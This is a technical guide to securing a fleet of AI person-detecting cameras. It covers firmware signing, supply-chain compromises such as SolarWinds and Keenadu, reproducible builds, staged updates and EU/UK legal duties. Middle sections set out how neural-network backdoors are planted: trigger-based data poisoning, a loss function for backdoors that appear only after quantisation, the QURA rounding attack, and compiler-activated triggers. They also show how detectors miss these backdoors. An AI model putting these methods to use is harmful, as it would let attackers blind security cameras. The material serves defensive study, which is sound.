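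A simpler arrangement gives the owner more freedom. The owner opens the case and holds down a button while the camera starts. The maker's bootloader then permanently erases the camera's cloud login, its attestation key and the key to the encrypted model. From then on, it accepts a kernel signed with the owner's key. The boot ROM still checks the maker's bootloader, so this needs no new fuses.

A thief can also press the button and get a working computer with a lens. However, they cannot put it back on the pole and pass it off as a genuine camera, because it can no longer sign an attestation report and the maker's server will refuse it.

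A maker that is about to stop issuing updates should make sure this option works in its last release. RFC 9124 says the last firmware should have no expiry date. The example maker would also have to remove the expiry date from the final timestamp, or every camera would report an attack a week after the signing service shut down.

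## Controlling the build and the origin of the model

A camera installs any update with a valid signature, and the signing service signs any release the maker's staff approve. An attacker who changes the software before it is approved therefore doesn't need the signing key or control of the update server. The staff are unlikely to notice the change, because they were expecting a release. All online cameras will then install the altered version within a day.

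### Malicious code under a genuine signature

The best-known case, discovered in 2020, involved Orion, a program SolarWinds sells to companies and government agencies for managing their networks. Intruders reached the servers that build Orion and first tested their access with harmless code, which went out to customers in an October 2019 update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They then added a backdoor using a program called Sunspot, which replaced source files during the build, just before compilation. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* includes a test-run log that shows the program tracking the build tool msbuild.exe and then looking for one particular source file. SolarWinds found that the intruders had not modified its source code repository, so a developer reviewing the code there would have found nothing wrong.

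Google Cloud documents that SolarWinds signed several malicious updates between March and May 2020 and posted them on its official update site. Rapid7 (2020) quotes SolarWinds' estimate that up to 18,000 organisations may have installed the code. Wu and colleagues cite reports of more than 30,000, which is probably closer to the total number of Orion customers. SolarWinds revoked its signing certificate in March 2021, about 12 weeks after disclosing the attack. Revocation affects genuine releases as well as malicious ones, so the company also had to rebuild and re-sign its software.

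In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Kaspersky had found a backdoor called Keenadu in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* traces it to a file called libVndxUtils.a in the firmware's source code. The file was in a folder for components from the chip manufacturer MediaTek, but MediaTek has no such component. The attacker added a call to this file in Android's logging library, which every app loads, so the backdoor ran inside every app.

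All the Alldocube tablet firmware that Kaspersky analysed had valid signatures, so Kaspersky considers it highly probable that the attacker got in during the build and not through the update server. On one model, the first release was clean, but every later one up to May 2024 contained the Keenadu backdoor, so updating the tablet installed it. Alldocube has since issued clean versions. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky's products detected Keenadu on about 13,000 devices, a count that excludes any device without those products.

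Keenadu could have passed a normal acceptance test because it shut down on tablets with a Chinese language setting and time zone, and its server sent no further code for two and a half months after activation. But it contacted that server from the start, and some owners noticed their tablets looking up strange internet addresses. The maker of the example camera can run each release on a test network before signing it and investigate any connection to a server not on its list.

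Kaspersky (2026) found another case in May. From 8 April, the official website of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images, offered installers that contained malicious code and carried the developer's signature. The attack went undetected for about a month. Kaspersky saw several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries, but only about a dozen machines received a further backdoor. Anyone examining a random infected computer would probably have found only a program that collects system information.

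### From source code to signature

The example camera's firmware combines code and data from many suppliers, and an attacker could interfere at any of these points:

| Point in the build | What an attacker could slip in | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor's kit | A compiled library that the camera maker cannot easily read | The vendor's own signed list of files |
| Open-source libraries | A malicious release, or a package with a name like a popular one | Fixed versions and hashes |
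| Compiler | Extra code in every program it produces | A comparison using an unrelated compiler |
| Build server | Source files altered during the build | A matching build on another machine |
| Training data | Pictures with a hidden trigger and a false label | Records of who supplied and labelled them |
| Pre-trained weights | A backdoor already trained into the model | Retraining, and tests for triggers |
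| Quantisation tool | Rounding that creates a backdoor | A check of every rounded weight |
| Compiler for the accelerator | Small arithmetic changes that activate a backdoor | Tests of the compiled model |

The attacker may also be an employee. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, mention a 2024 case at the Chinese company ByteDance, where an intern allegedly planted malicious code in an AI training system.

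### Component lists and outdated libraries

A component list, or software bill of materials, gives the name, version, supplier and ideally the hash of every library in the firmware. When someone publishes a flaw in a library, the maker can search the list and learn within minutes whether its cameras contain an affected version.

Known flaws in old libraries are a more common problem than deliberate sabotage. *AUTOFIRM* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,901 firmware images from 37 manufacturers, including 102 from the camera maker Foscam. Its program unpacked each image, looked for 349 libraries by file name, read the version from text inside the file and compared it with a database of published flaws. It found 2,729 distinct flaws. Manufacturers left an outdated library in place in 67.3 percent of cases, and those that did update took 1.34 years on average. At that pace, a manufacturer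 with monthly releases would ship the old library in about 16 of them before replacing it.

These figures are best used as a baseline, because the flaw database dates from 2023. The program matches libraries by name and version, so if a manufacturer repairs an old library without changing its version number, the program still counts it as vulnerable. It also counts flaws in functions that the device never uses, but it misses libraries in encrypted firmware. A newer study that recognises repaired code could report fewer flaws even if manufacturers had not improved.

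A list based on names would not have exposed Keenadu, because libVndxUtils.a would have appeared as another MediaTek component. The camera maker should therefore obtain a signed list of files and hashes from its chip vendor and investigate any file in the vendor's folders that is not on that list.

### Provenance and matching builds

Provenance is a record of which source, tools and machine produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification, grades how hard the record is to falsify. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so a developer cannot simply write a false one on a laptop. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own scripts.

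The in-toto framework links the records of separate build steps. The maker signs a plan that lists the steps, such as compiling, quantising and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Each step produces a signed record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Before signing a release, the signing service checks that the right party signed each record and that the inputs of each step match the outputs of the one before. If someone swaps the model file between quantisation and packaging, the hashes differ and the service does not sign the release.

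This would not have detected the SolarWinds attack, where the swap happened within a single step, so the record could have named the correct source version alongside the hash of the malicious program. Level 3 would have made the attack harder. If each build starts on a fresh machine, a program like Sunspot cannot stay on the server between builds unless the attacker has also infected the machine template.

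Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence. Two parties with separate machines and administrators build the firmware from the same source and compare the hashes. The hashes match only if the builds are identical bit for bit, so the maker has to keep the tool versions the same and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, folder names and file order. The signing service accepts a release only if the hashes match.

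Rebuilding the software on a clean second machine would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the two machines would have produced different files. Keenadu would have gone undetected because its malicious library was in the source code, so both machines would have produced the same file.

Two machines will also produce identical builds if both use the same malicious compiler. To test for this, the maker compiles the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the second result is identical to the compiler already in use, that compiler probably contains only what is in its source. This is a lot of work for a small company, which could reasonably rely on an open-source project that publishes such a comparison.

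### Public logs and signed models

The maker's private signing log helps only while an intruder cannot alter the log or the list of releases it is compared with. A public log is a list that anyone can read and nobody should be able to shorten or edit. Like the camera's file system, it uses a hash tree, and the log operator signs the top hash. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

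If the camera refuses any manifest without such a proof, someone who steals the signing key has to publish every forged release where the maker can see it, though the maker must check the log to notice. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of the log to different readers, so independent witnesses should sign the top hash too. A public log does little against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because the malicious code arrives in a release that everyone expects to find there.

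Model signing works like the signed manifest of the camera's model package, except that the signer is the publisher of the weights. The camera maker can use the signature to check that it downloaded the weights the publisher released. The signature does not show how the publisher trained the weights or whether the publisher checked the training data.

Training is hard to reproduce. Graphics chips often add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so rounding errors differ and the weights come out slightly different. Quantisation and compilation are easier to repeat exactly. The maker can therefore use a second build to verify every step after training, but for training it has to rely on signed records of the pictures, labels, code and starting weights.

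### How a trigger gets into a model

A backdoored model works normally except on pictures that contain a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose before training. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, used a standard method to create one. They placed a white square of 3×3 pixels in the corner of 10 percent of the 32×32-pixel training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures to the attacker's chosen class, and trained the model as usual. The model classified 90.8 percent of normal pictures correctly and put 99.8 percent of pictures with the square into the attacker's class. On traffic signs, the figures were 96.0 and 99.4 percent.

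To attack the example camera this way, someone could add training pictures of people with a particular umbrella and leave the people unlabelled. The model would learn to treat a person with that umbrella as background. A backdoor's author can train this weakness in at every distance and angle, without having to search for one in a finished model as the designer of an adversarial patch does. Like a patch, the trigger has to be large enough for the camera to see.

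An accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test pictures do not contain the trigger. Trying every pattern is impossible, since even a 6×6-pixel square with only eight possible colours has 8³⁶ variants, or about 3 × 10³².

Detection programs look for indirect signs of a backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. In one of Pandey and Ye's full-precision models, the target class scored 215.6 on their measure of the change's size, compared with a median of 282.1.

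Pandey and Ye tested five detection methods on two backdoored models. At full precision, Neural Cleanse found both backdoors and the other four methods found neither. After conversion to 8 bits, no method found either backdoor, although the triggers worked as well as before. For the model with the scores above, Neural Cleanse now gave every class the same score, 27.9.

This small study covers one simple attack and one network design. The 8-bit conversion may also have been incomplete, because the PyTorch function Pandey and Ye used leaves convolutional layers, which make up most of this network, at full precision by default. The search probably failed because it could no longer calculate useful gradients, and the result on a camera's fully quantised model could be different. Pandey and Ye sensibly advise running detectors before quantisation and also testing the exact configuration that will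 be deployed.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Some backdoors have no effect until the camera maker quantises the model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which proposes a way to remove them, describes this as a supply-chain threat because the published full-precision model appears harmless. The attacker trains the model to minimise

L(f(x), y) + α × L(f(x_t), y) + β × L(f_Q(x_t), y_t)

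Here f is the full-precision model, f_Q is its quantised version and L measures the error. The input x is an ordinary picture, x_t is the same picture with the trigger, y is the correct answer and y_t is the answer the attacker wants. The first two terms train the full-precision model to answer correctly with and without the trigger. The third trains the quantised model to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. α and β set the balance between these aims.

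Such training can work because rounding magnifies small differences. If the quantised model stores weights in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.0149 becomes 0.01 and one of 0.0151 becomes 0.02. The gap between them grows fiftyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.01. An attacker who places many weights just above or below such boundaries can prepare a large change that happens only during rounding.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) tested an image classifier of this kind. At full precision it was about 83 percent accurate, the same as a model with an ordinary backdoor. After conversion to 8 bits, its trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem also affects language models. They built translation models that never confused friend and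 foe in tests at 16 bits, but swapped them in up to 85 percent of cases after quantisation.

The quantisation tool can also add a backdoor to a clean model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called QURA. Quantisation tools usually ask for a small set of sample pictures to measure the range of values inside the model. QURA adds a trigger to copies of these pictures and works out whether rounding each weight up or down would strengthen the backdoor. It then rounds selected weights in that direction and adjusts the rounding of the others to preserve accuracy. These are some of the results at 8 bits:

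| Model and number of classes | Accuracy after normal quantisation | Accuracy after QURA | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, 200 | 53.4% | 20.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG-16, 100 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 83.6% |
| ViT, 10 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| ViT, 200 | 73.7% | 74.7% | 98.1% |

An accuracy test would expose the attack on ResNet-18 with 200 classes, but not the attacks on ViT, a newer type of network. At 4 bits, where each rounding choice changes a weight more, the trigger worked in 78 to 100 percent of cases and accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. The detection method Neural Cleanse caught most of the backdoored models until the researchers adapted the attack to evade it.

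The maker can detect this kind of tampering without searching for a trigger. If it decides always to round to the nearest step, every stored integer q must satisfy

|w − s × q| ≤ s / 2

where w is the original weight and s is the size of a step. The only exceptions are weights beyond the largest or smallest value that 8 bits can hold. A short script, written separately from the quantisation tool, can recalculate s and check millions of weights in seconds. QURA would fail this check because it rounds many weights the wrong way. A tool that deliberately uses other rounding to improve accuracy would fail too, so the maker would have to give up that improvement. The check also does not detect a model whose author prepared the weights for normal rounding. For those, Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that even minor changes to the quantisation process can weaken or disable the backdoor, which is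 a reason to retrain downloaded weights and not to publish the exact settings.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor produced with official, unmodified compilers. Neural network compilers combine and reorder calculations to make them faster. Because computers round after each floating-point operation, this changes the results slightly, typically by less than a millionth. On ordinary pictures, the difference almost never changes the model's answer.

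The attack amplifies the difference in three steps:

1. The attacker splits the model at an early layer and designs a trigger that produces unusually large values there.
2. The attacker sets a threshold that these values exceed only in the compiled model. If the original gives 0.7000001 and the compiled version gives 0.7000004, a threshold of 0.7000002 leaves zero in the first and a tiny positive number in the second.
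3. The attacker trains the rest of the model to give a chosen answer whenever anything passes the threshold.

The tests covered six image classifiers and three compilers, on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as expected by chance, and four detection methods gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked in 96.6 to 100 percent of cases. The original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.9 percent of ordinary pictures, so comparing them on a normal test set would show almost no difference.

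An attacker can also target the backdoor at one combination of compiler and chip. One such backdoor worked 99.8 percent of the time on its target combination and no more often than chance on five others. A maker that tests with a different compiler from the one it uses for production could therefore miss the backdoor.

Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. On three models, the attack's success rate fell from about 100 percent to 24.4, 18.4 and 4.8 percent, still above the chance rates of about 10, 10 and 1 percent.

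Chen, Peng and colleagues also looked for natural triggers in 100 popular public models and found them in 31. These are less alarming than the deliberate backdoors because the triggers were large and the search started from pictures adjusted until the model's two highest scores were nearly equal, so that a tiny difference could change the result. The finding shows that compilers can change some borderline answers, but it does not show that a stranger could use such a trigger to hide from a camera.

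The example camera's accelerator works mainly with integers, and adding integers gives the same total in any order. This attack should therefore have fewer numerical differences to exploit than in the experiments, which used floating-point numbers. But the accelerator still rescales and rounds results between layers, and some software leaves a few layers in floating point. No test in the paper used a camera accelerator, so the maker cannot assume that its own is safe. Compilers for such chips also often quantise the model while compiling it, which could activate a backdoor designed to be triggered by that rounding.

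### Testing the model that ships

The maker should run a detector such as Neural Cleanse on the full-precision weights, but decide whether to release the model by testing the compiled version on a production camera. One useful test pastes 1,000 simple patterns, such as coloured squares, logos and umbrellas, onto each of 500 pictures of people. The camera processes the resulting 500,000 pictures in just over nine hours at 15 frames a second, and a server runs the full-precision model on the same pictures. Ordinary rounding errors should be spread across many patterns, so the maker should stop the release if any one pattern makes the compiled model miss most of the people and the full-precision model does not miss them.

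Comparing the two models does not reveal a backdoor that works at every precision, because both models will agree. The maker therefore also looks for any pattern that hides far more people than a plain patch of the same size. Finding one does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, since clean models also have adversarial patches. An unusually small or simple pattern is more suspicious, but the maker needs to fix the weakness either way.

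No current test can rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try. Four of the five detectors in Pandey and Ye's study missed even a white square used as a trigger, and attackers can adapt to the detectors that work. Training from random starting weights on the maker's own pictures removes the risk from downloaded weights, but it needs far more data, and a dishonest labeller could still add a trigger.

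The camera's movement check and masked detector runs give some protection against a trigger that testing missed. The movement check does not use the model, and a mask that covers the umbrella but leaves enough of the person visible prevents the backdoor from activating.

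## Keeping a fleet secure after installation

A firmware release can pass every laboratory test and still fail on a pole-mounted camera with a weak mobile signal in midwinter. The maker of the example camera therefore needs to find such faults before they reach all 5,000 cameras. It also needs a plan for attacks that begin years after the sale, including those that no update can stop.

### Releasing an update in stages

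In a staged release, the maker offers the update to a few cameras, watches them and then offers it to more. The pilot group of 50 cameras should cover every hardware batch, mobile carrier and climate in the fleet.

| Stage | Cameras updated | Wait before the next stage | What the maker watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50 | 2 days | Failed starts, returns to the old slot, missed calls, frame rate, temperature |
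| 10 percent | 500 | 3 days | The same, and the number of alerts compared with cameras on the old version |
| All | 5,000 | None | Failures by batch and carrier, and cameras that have not updated |

A fault that affects one camera in 20 has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of appearing in at least one of the 50 pilot cameras. A fault that affects one in 100 has only a 39 percent chance of appearing at this first stage, but a 99 percent chance at the second.

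A weaker detector is harder to notice than a failed start because the camera stays online. Suppose each camera raises 40 alerts a day and the new model misses 5 percent of the people the old one detected. The pilot group would raise 1,900 alerts a day instead of 2,000, but chance typically moves that total by about 45. At the second stage, the loss would be 1,000 alerts out of 20,000, about seven times the typical variation. Real alerts come in clusters, so the variation will be larger. Comparing the updated cameras with the others on the same day removes most of the effect of the weather.

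Releasing an update in stages leaves cameras exposed for longer if the update fixes a known flaw. With daily polling, a camera waits half a day on average once the maker offers it the update, so releasing to all 5,000 cameras at once gives 2,500 camera-days of exposure (5,000 × 0.5). The staged schedule offers the update to 50 cameras immediately, 450 after two days and 4,500 after five days, which gives 25,900 camera-days (50 × 0.5 + 450 × 2.5 + 4,500 × 5.5).

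Whether staging is worth the extra 23,400 camera-days depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose one release in 100 would disable every camera that installs it, and the spare slot could not repair them. Staging then saves about 50 cameras per release on average. If a hijacked camera is as bad as a disabled one, staging is worthwhile as long as attackers hijack fewer than about one in 470 unpatched cameras each day.

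For urgent fixes, the maker can have the pilot group poll every hour and shorten the stages to six hours and one day. This cuts exposure to about 8,200 camera-days, and staging remains worthwhile as long as attackers hijack no more than about one camera in 115 a day.

Staging also lets an attacker hide an update for longer. The maker has to keep signing timestamps for the old release until the last stage begins on day five, so the eight-day limit on hiding an update starts then and the attacker can hide it for 13 days.

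### What the cameras report, and what silence may mean

Nobody can log in to an outbound-only camera to see what is wrong, so the camera has to send the evidence. If each camera sends a one-kilobyte summary every day, the whole fleet sends only 5 megabytes a day.

| Report | Possible attack | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation matches no approved version | Altered firmware | A release missing from the server's list |
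| A signature or hash check failed | A forged or swapped update | A damaged download |
| An expired manifest | Someone is withholding an update | A failed signing service |
| The stored test picture gives different boxes | An altered model | A faulty accelerator |
| Person-sized movement with no detection | A worn pattern or film on the lens | Dogs and headlights |
| Many scores just below the threshold | A worn pattern | Fog or a dirty lens |

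The last two rows are most useful when compared across many cameras. If 2 percent of person-sized moving objects normally score between 0.05 and 0.25, and the share rises to 10 percent at one site, someone should clean the lens. The same rise at 40 sites with clear weather suggests that an adversarial pattern is circulating. The camera can report these figures as counts, without sending pictures.

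The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of products with software or electronics, will make some of this compulsory. Its requirements include reporting corrupted data and possible unauthorised access, and recording relevant internal activity. However, an intruder who controls a running camera can make it send normal reports.

A silent camera may have lost power or its mobile signal, been stolen, had its connection blocked, or stopped at startup because its firmware was altered. If 1 percent of a 5,000-camera fleet misses its daily call for harmless reasons, 50 cameras are silent each day, more than one technician can visit. The operator should first compare each silent camera with its neighbours. When 30 cameras on one carrier go silent together, the likely cause is an outage, though someone may be blocking them. The technician should visit a camera sooner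 if it is silent while its neighbours are working.

If each camera sent an hourly message over the connection that carries alerts, a missing message would reveal a theft within about an hour instead of a day. When a camera reconnects after a long silence, the server should allow it only to attest and update until its attestation report matches an approved firmware version. Someone should also check that the camera is still on the right pole, because a thief who leaves the firmware unchanged can pass attestation and use the camera's login.

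### Three incidents that need different responses

| | A pattern that defeats the model | A published firmware flaw | A signing key that may be stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signature check help? | No, no file has changed | Yes, it protects delivery of the fix | No, it accepts the thief's files |
| First day | Print the pattern and test it; warn operators | Find the affected versions; turn off the faulty feature | Stop signing; start replacing the key |
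| Lasting fix | None known; a retrained model helps for a time | Corrected firmware | A new key, if the stolen one is replaceable |
| Release schedule | Routine | Urgent if attackers can reach the flaw | A short pilot, then everyone |

### When a printed pattern is circulating

The maker should first repeat the walking test with the published pattern and the usual controls, because many such patterns do not work on real products. If this one works, it probably works on all 5,000 cameras, since they run the same model.

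Within a day, a command can lower the detection threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, the lowest value the signed package permits. This will increase false alarms. Sites where a missed person would do serious harm may also need the infrared sensor or a guard while the maker retrains the model.

Retraining a detector may not be enough to stop an old adversarial pattern. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) designed adversarial patches on public detectors and tested them on versions of the same detectors they had retrained from scratch. The table shows average precision for detecting people in stored pictures, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

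| Detector | No patch | Grey patch | Patch designed on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv2, retrained | 62.7 | 47.1 | 7.5 |
| YOLOv3, original | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv3, retrained | 74.5 | 57.5 | 36.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, original | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, retrained | 82.1 | 50.8 | 19.6 |

Retraining helped only YOLOv3, where the old patch still lowered the score by 21 points more than a grey patch did. On the other two detectors, the old patch worked slightly better after retraining. The retraining did not include the patches, so the results apply to a maker that simply trains the same design again.

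Changing to a newer detector design may help more. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested 280 patches on 28 detectors and found YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 the most robust. However, patches designed on the larger versions of those two also transferred best to other detectors. Many older adversarial shirts no longer work, which suggests that patterns lose their effect over time. But Yan and colleagues report that their patches transfer across versions of the same detector series.

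Training the detector on the circulating pattern is the more direct remedy. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), all the detectors trained on patches resisted first-generation patches better than the ordinary detector did. But patches designed against the retrained detectors did more damage on average than the first generation had. Training on more patches helped further, so the maker should train on many variants of the pattern.

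The results of *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patches on road signs, are more encouraging. Patches designed on other detectors or with synthetic images succeeded only 2.7 to 13.5 percent of the time against two adversarially trained detectors. Patches designed on those two detectors for a whole class of sign succeeded 5.1 and 17.7 percent of the time. But in the clothing experiment described earlier, newly designed clothes defeated an adversarially trained detector in most frames. The patches in *REAP* were only 10 inches square, which probably explains part of the difference. None of the transferred patches were designed on the same detector before its adversarial training, so the benchmark does not directly test whether an old patch still works after that training.

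The maker could instead give different cameras different models, so that one pattern does not defeat them all. This gives limited protection because an attacker can design one pattern against several models at once. One such pattern by Wu and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's score to 17.5 and Faster R-CNN's to 23.2, compared with 10.7 and 23.5 for patterns made for each detector alone. Using three models would also triple the maker's testing, and that time is better spent on one model and a second kind of sensor.

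### When someone publishes a firmware flaw

The maker searches its component lists for the affected library and then checks whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. On an outbound-only camera, a flaw in an unused login service may be unreachable, but one in the code that reads server replies, QR codes or radio signals needs an urgent fix. If the maker can turn off the faulty feature by command, doing so protects the cameras while it prepares the update.

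The maker builds the fix on two machines, signs it and releases it on the urgent schedule. The release should contain as little as possible besides the fix, because a new model would need another walking test. After the last stage, the server lists the cameras still on the old version and restricts them to the update service.

AI has reduced the time available for this work. It helped to find cryptographic weaknesses in November and December 2026. Those findings don't show how fast it can find flaws in cameras, but a maker should not plan on a flaw staying hidden for years. Manufacturers in the *AUTOFIRM* study took more than a year on average to update a library, which is far too slow.

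Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. Anyone who extracts the old and new firmware can compare them to see what changed, and AI can speed up that comparison. The time to update the rest of the fleet is therefore limited once the first pilot camera receives the fix, even if the maker has announced nothing.

The routine schedule updates every online camera within six days, which is fast enough if an attacker needs 30 days to turn a fix into a working attack. But even the urgent schedule can take 54 hours, too slow if the attacker needs only one day. The maker can shorten the urgent schedule by sending a notice over the connection each camera already keeps open for alerts. With two stages of six hours and a download of about an hour, most of the fleet would have the fix in roughly 13 hours. A shorter second stage leaves less time to spot a weaker detector, which is another reason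 to leave the model out of security fixes.

### When a signing key may be stolen

The maker should treat a credible suspicion that a signing key was stolen as a theft. Replacing a key after a false alarm takes a few days of work, while waiting for proof gives a thief time to reach the whole fleet. Staff stop all signing, save the logs and find out which key is at risk. They also secure the update server, since a thief needs some way to deliver a forged file.

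If it is a working key, they use the root key to certify a new one. The cameras' current firmware is signed with the old key, so if the cameras revoke that key before installing firmware signed with the new one, they may refuse to run their own software at the next restart.

1. Sign the current release again with the new key and a higher version number.
2. Install it on the pilot group for two hours, then offer it to every camera.
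3. Have each camera confirm the new copy and place it in both slots.
4. Have the camera revoke the old key.

Skipping the short pilot would be reckless because a mistake in a key change could lock every camera out of future updates.

If someone steals the signing key, the signing log may not show whether they have used it, because they can sign files elsewhere with a copy. The best evidence that they have used it is an attestation report that matches no approved release. A camera already running the thief's firmware can ignore the change to a new key, so the server should block that camera and a technician should replace it.

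If the root key is stolen, the maker cannot replace it on cameras whose fuses hold only that key's hash. Those cameras are then protected from forged downloads only if they also require a second signature.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026. The requirement includes products sold before the Act's main rules apply, so it covers installed fleets sold in the EU.

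| | Flaw that attackers are using | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers report once, through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to the European Commission's summary of the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, each report goes to the incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), confirms that the platform opened on time. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform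 Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source software must report too, to the extent that they help develop the product.

Under these rules, a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith does not require a report unless attackers use it. A stolen signing key probably counts as a severe incident even if no camera has accepted a forged file, because the definition includes events capable of introducing malicious code. The circulating pattern is harder to classify. It exploits a weakness in the product, but the Act's examples concern matters such as faulty authentication. A maker that is unsure can report voluntarily, and reporting does not in itself increase its liability.

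Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt from them unless the maker substantially modifies the product after that date. For newer products, the main rules on updates are:

- The maker must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A product with a longer expected life needs longer support, so a camera designed for ten years should get about ten.
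- Security updates must be free in most cases and, where technically feasible, separate from new features.
- Automatic updates must be on by default where applicable, with a way to opt out. The Act's introduction exempts products for professional networks where users would not expect them, which may include a town's cameras.
- Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later.
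- Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

Fines for breaking these rules or the reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act lists home security cameras among the products that need a stricter assessment before sale. A camera for public poles does not clearly fit that category, so its maker should establish early whether it does. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces non-binding guidance from July 2026, with 67 practical examples, on topics including support periods and substantial modification.

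The UK's rules are much narrower. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), in force since April 2024, ban shared default passwords and require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and an end date for security updates. A maker may extend the published period but not shorten it. The regulations set no minimum period, although the consumer group Which? has called for one, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*. In a government survey, *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, manufacturers said complex supply chains made it hard to state a period.

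These rules concern consumer products, but a maker that sells only to businesses may still have to follow them. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites an official example in which the rules cover a smart camera sold only to businesses because another distributor offered the same model to consumers. The most serious violations can bring fines of £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (*New product security regime for smart devices*). The law may become stricter, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology.

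### When support ends but the key still works

Support for a product line lasts longer than support for any one camera. If the maker sells a model from 2027 to 2031 and supports each unit for ten years, it needs the signing keys until 2041. Under the EU rule, an update issued in 2041 must stay available until 2051, 24 years after the first sale.

The keys still work after the last release, and the cameras still trust them. The maker then has to decide what to do with them:

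| Choice | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the keys | Nobody can steal them | Nobody can fix a later flaw in the maker's firmware |
| Keep them in a safe | Emergency fixes remain possible | Staff leave, nobody checks the log and a theft goes unnoticed |
| Transfer them to another company | Someone can continue support | The new owner can put any firmware on every camera |

Destroying the keys is the safest choice if the last release lets owners install their own firmware. Otherwise, the maker should transfer the keys only to a company that has agreed to continue support, and have an independent custodian approve every signature. The EU Act suggests that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, either publicly or to a company that will handle flaws. The code alone would not help owners whose cameras accept only firmware signed by the maker.

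A bankrupt maker could lose control of its signing keys, because whoever sells off its assets may sell the keys too. The Act will require a maker to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes down. That warning may come too late to arrange a custodian for the keys, so a town buying 5,000 cameras should include that arrangement in the purchase contract.

The maker also has to keep paying for the internet domain that the cameras contact for as long as any camera might still use it. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain, obtain a valid certificate for it and answer the cameras' daily calls. The stranger cannot install firmware without a signing key, but can learn where the cameras are and may be able to send them commands. The final firmware release should therefore make the cameras refuse remote commands.
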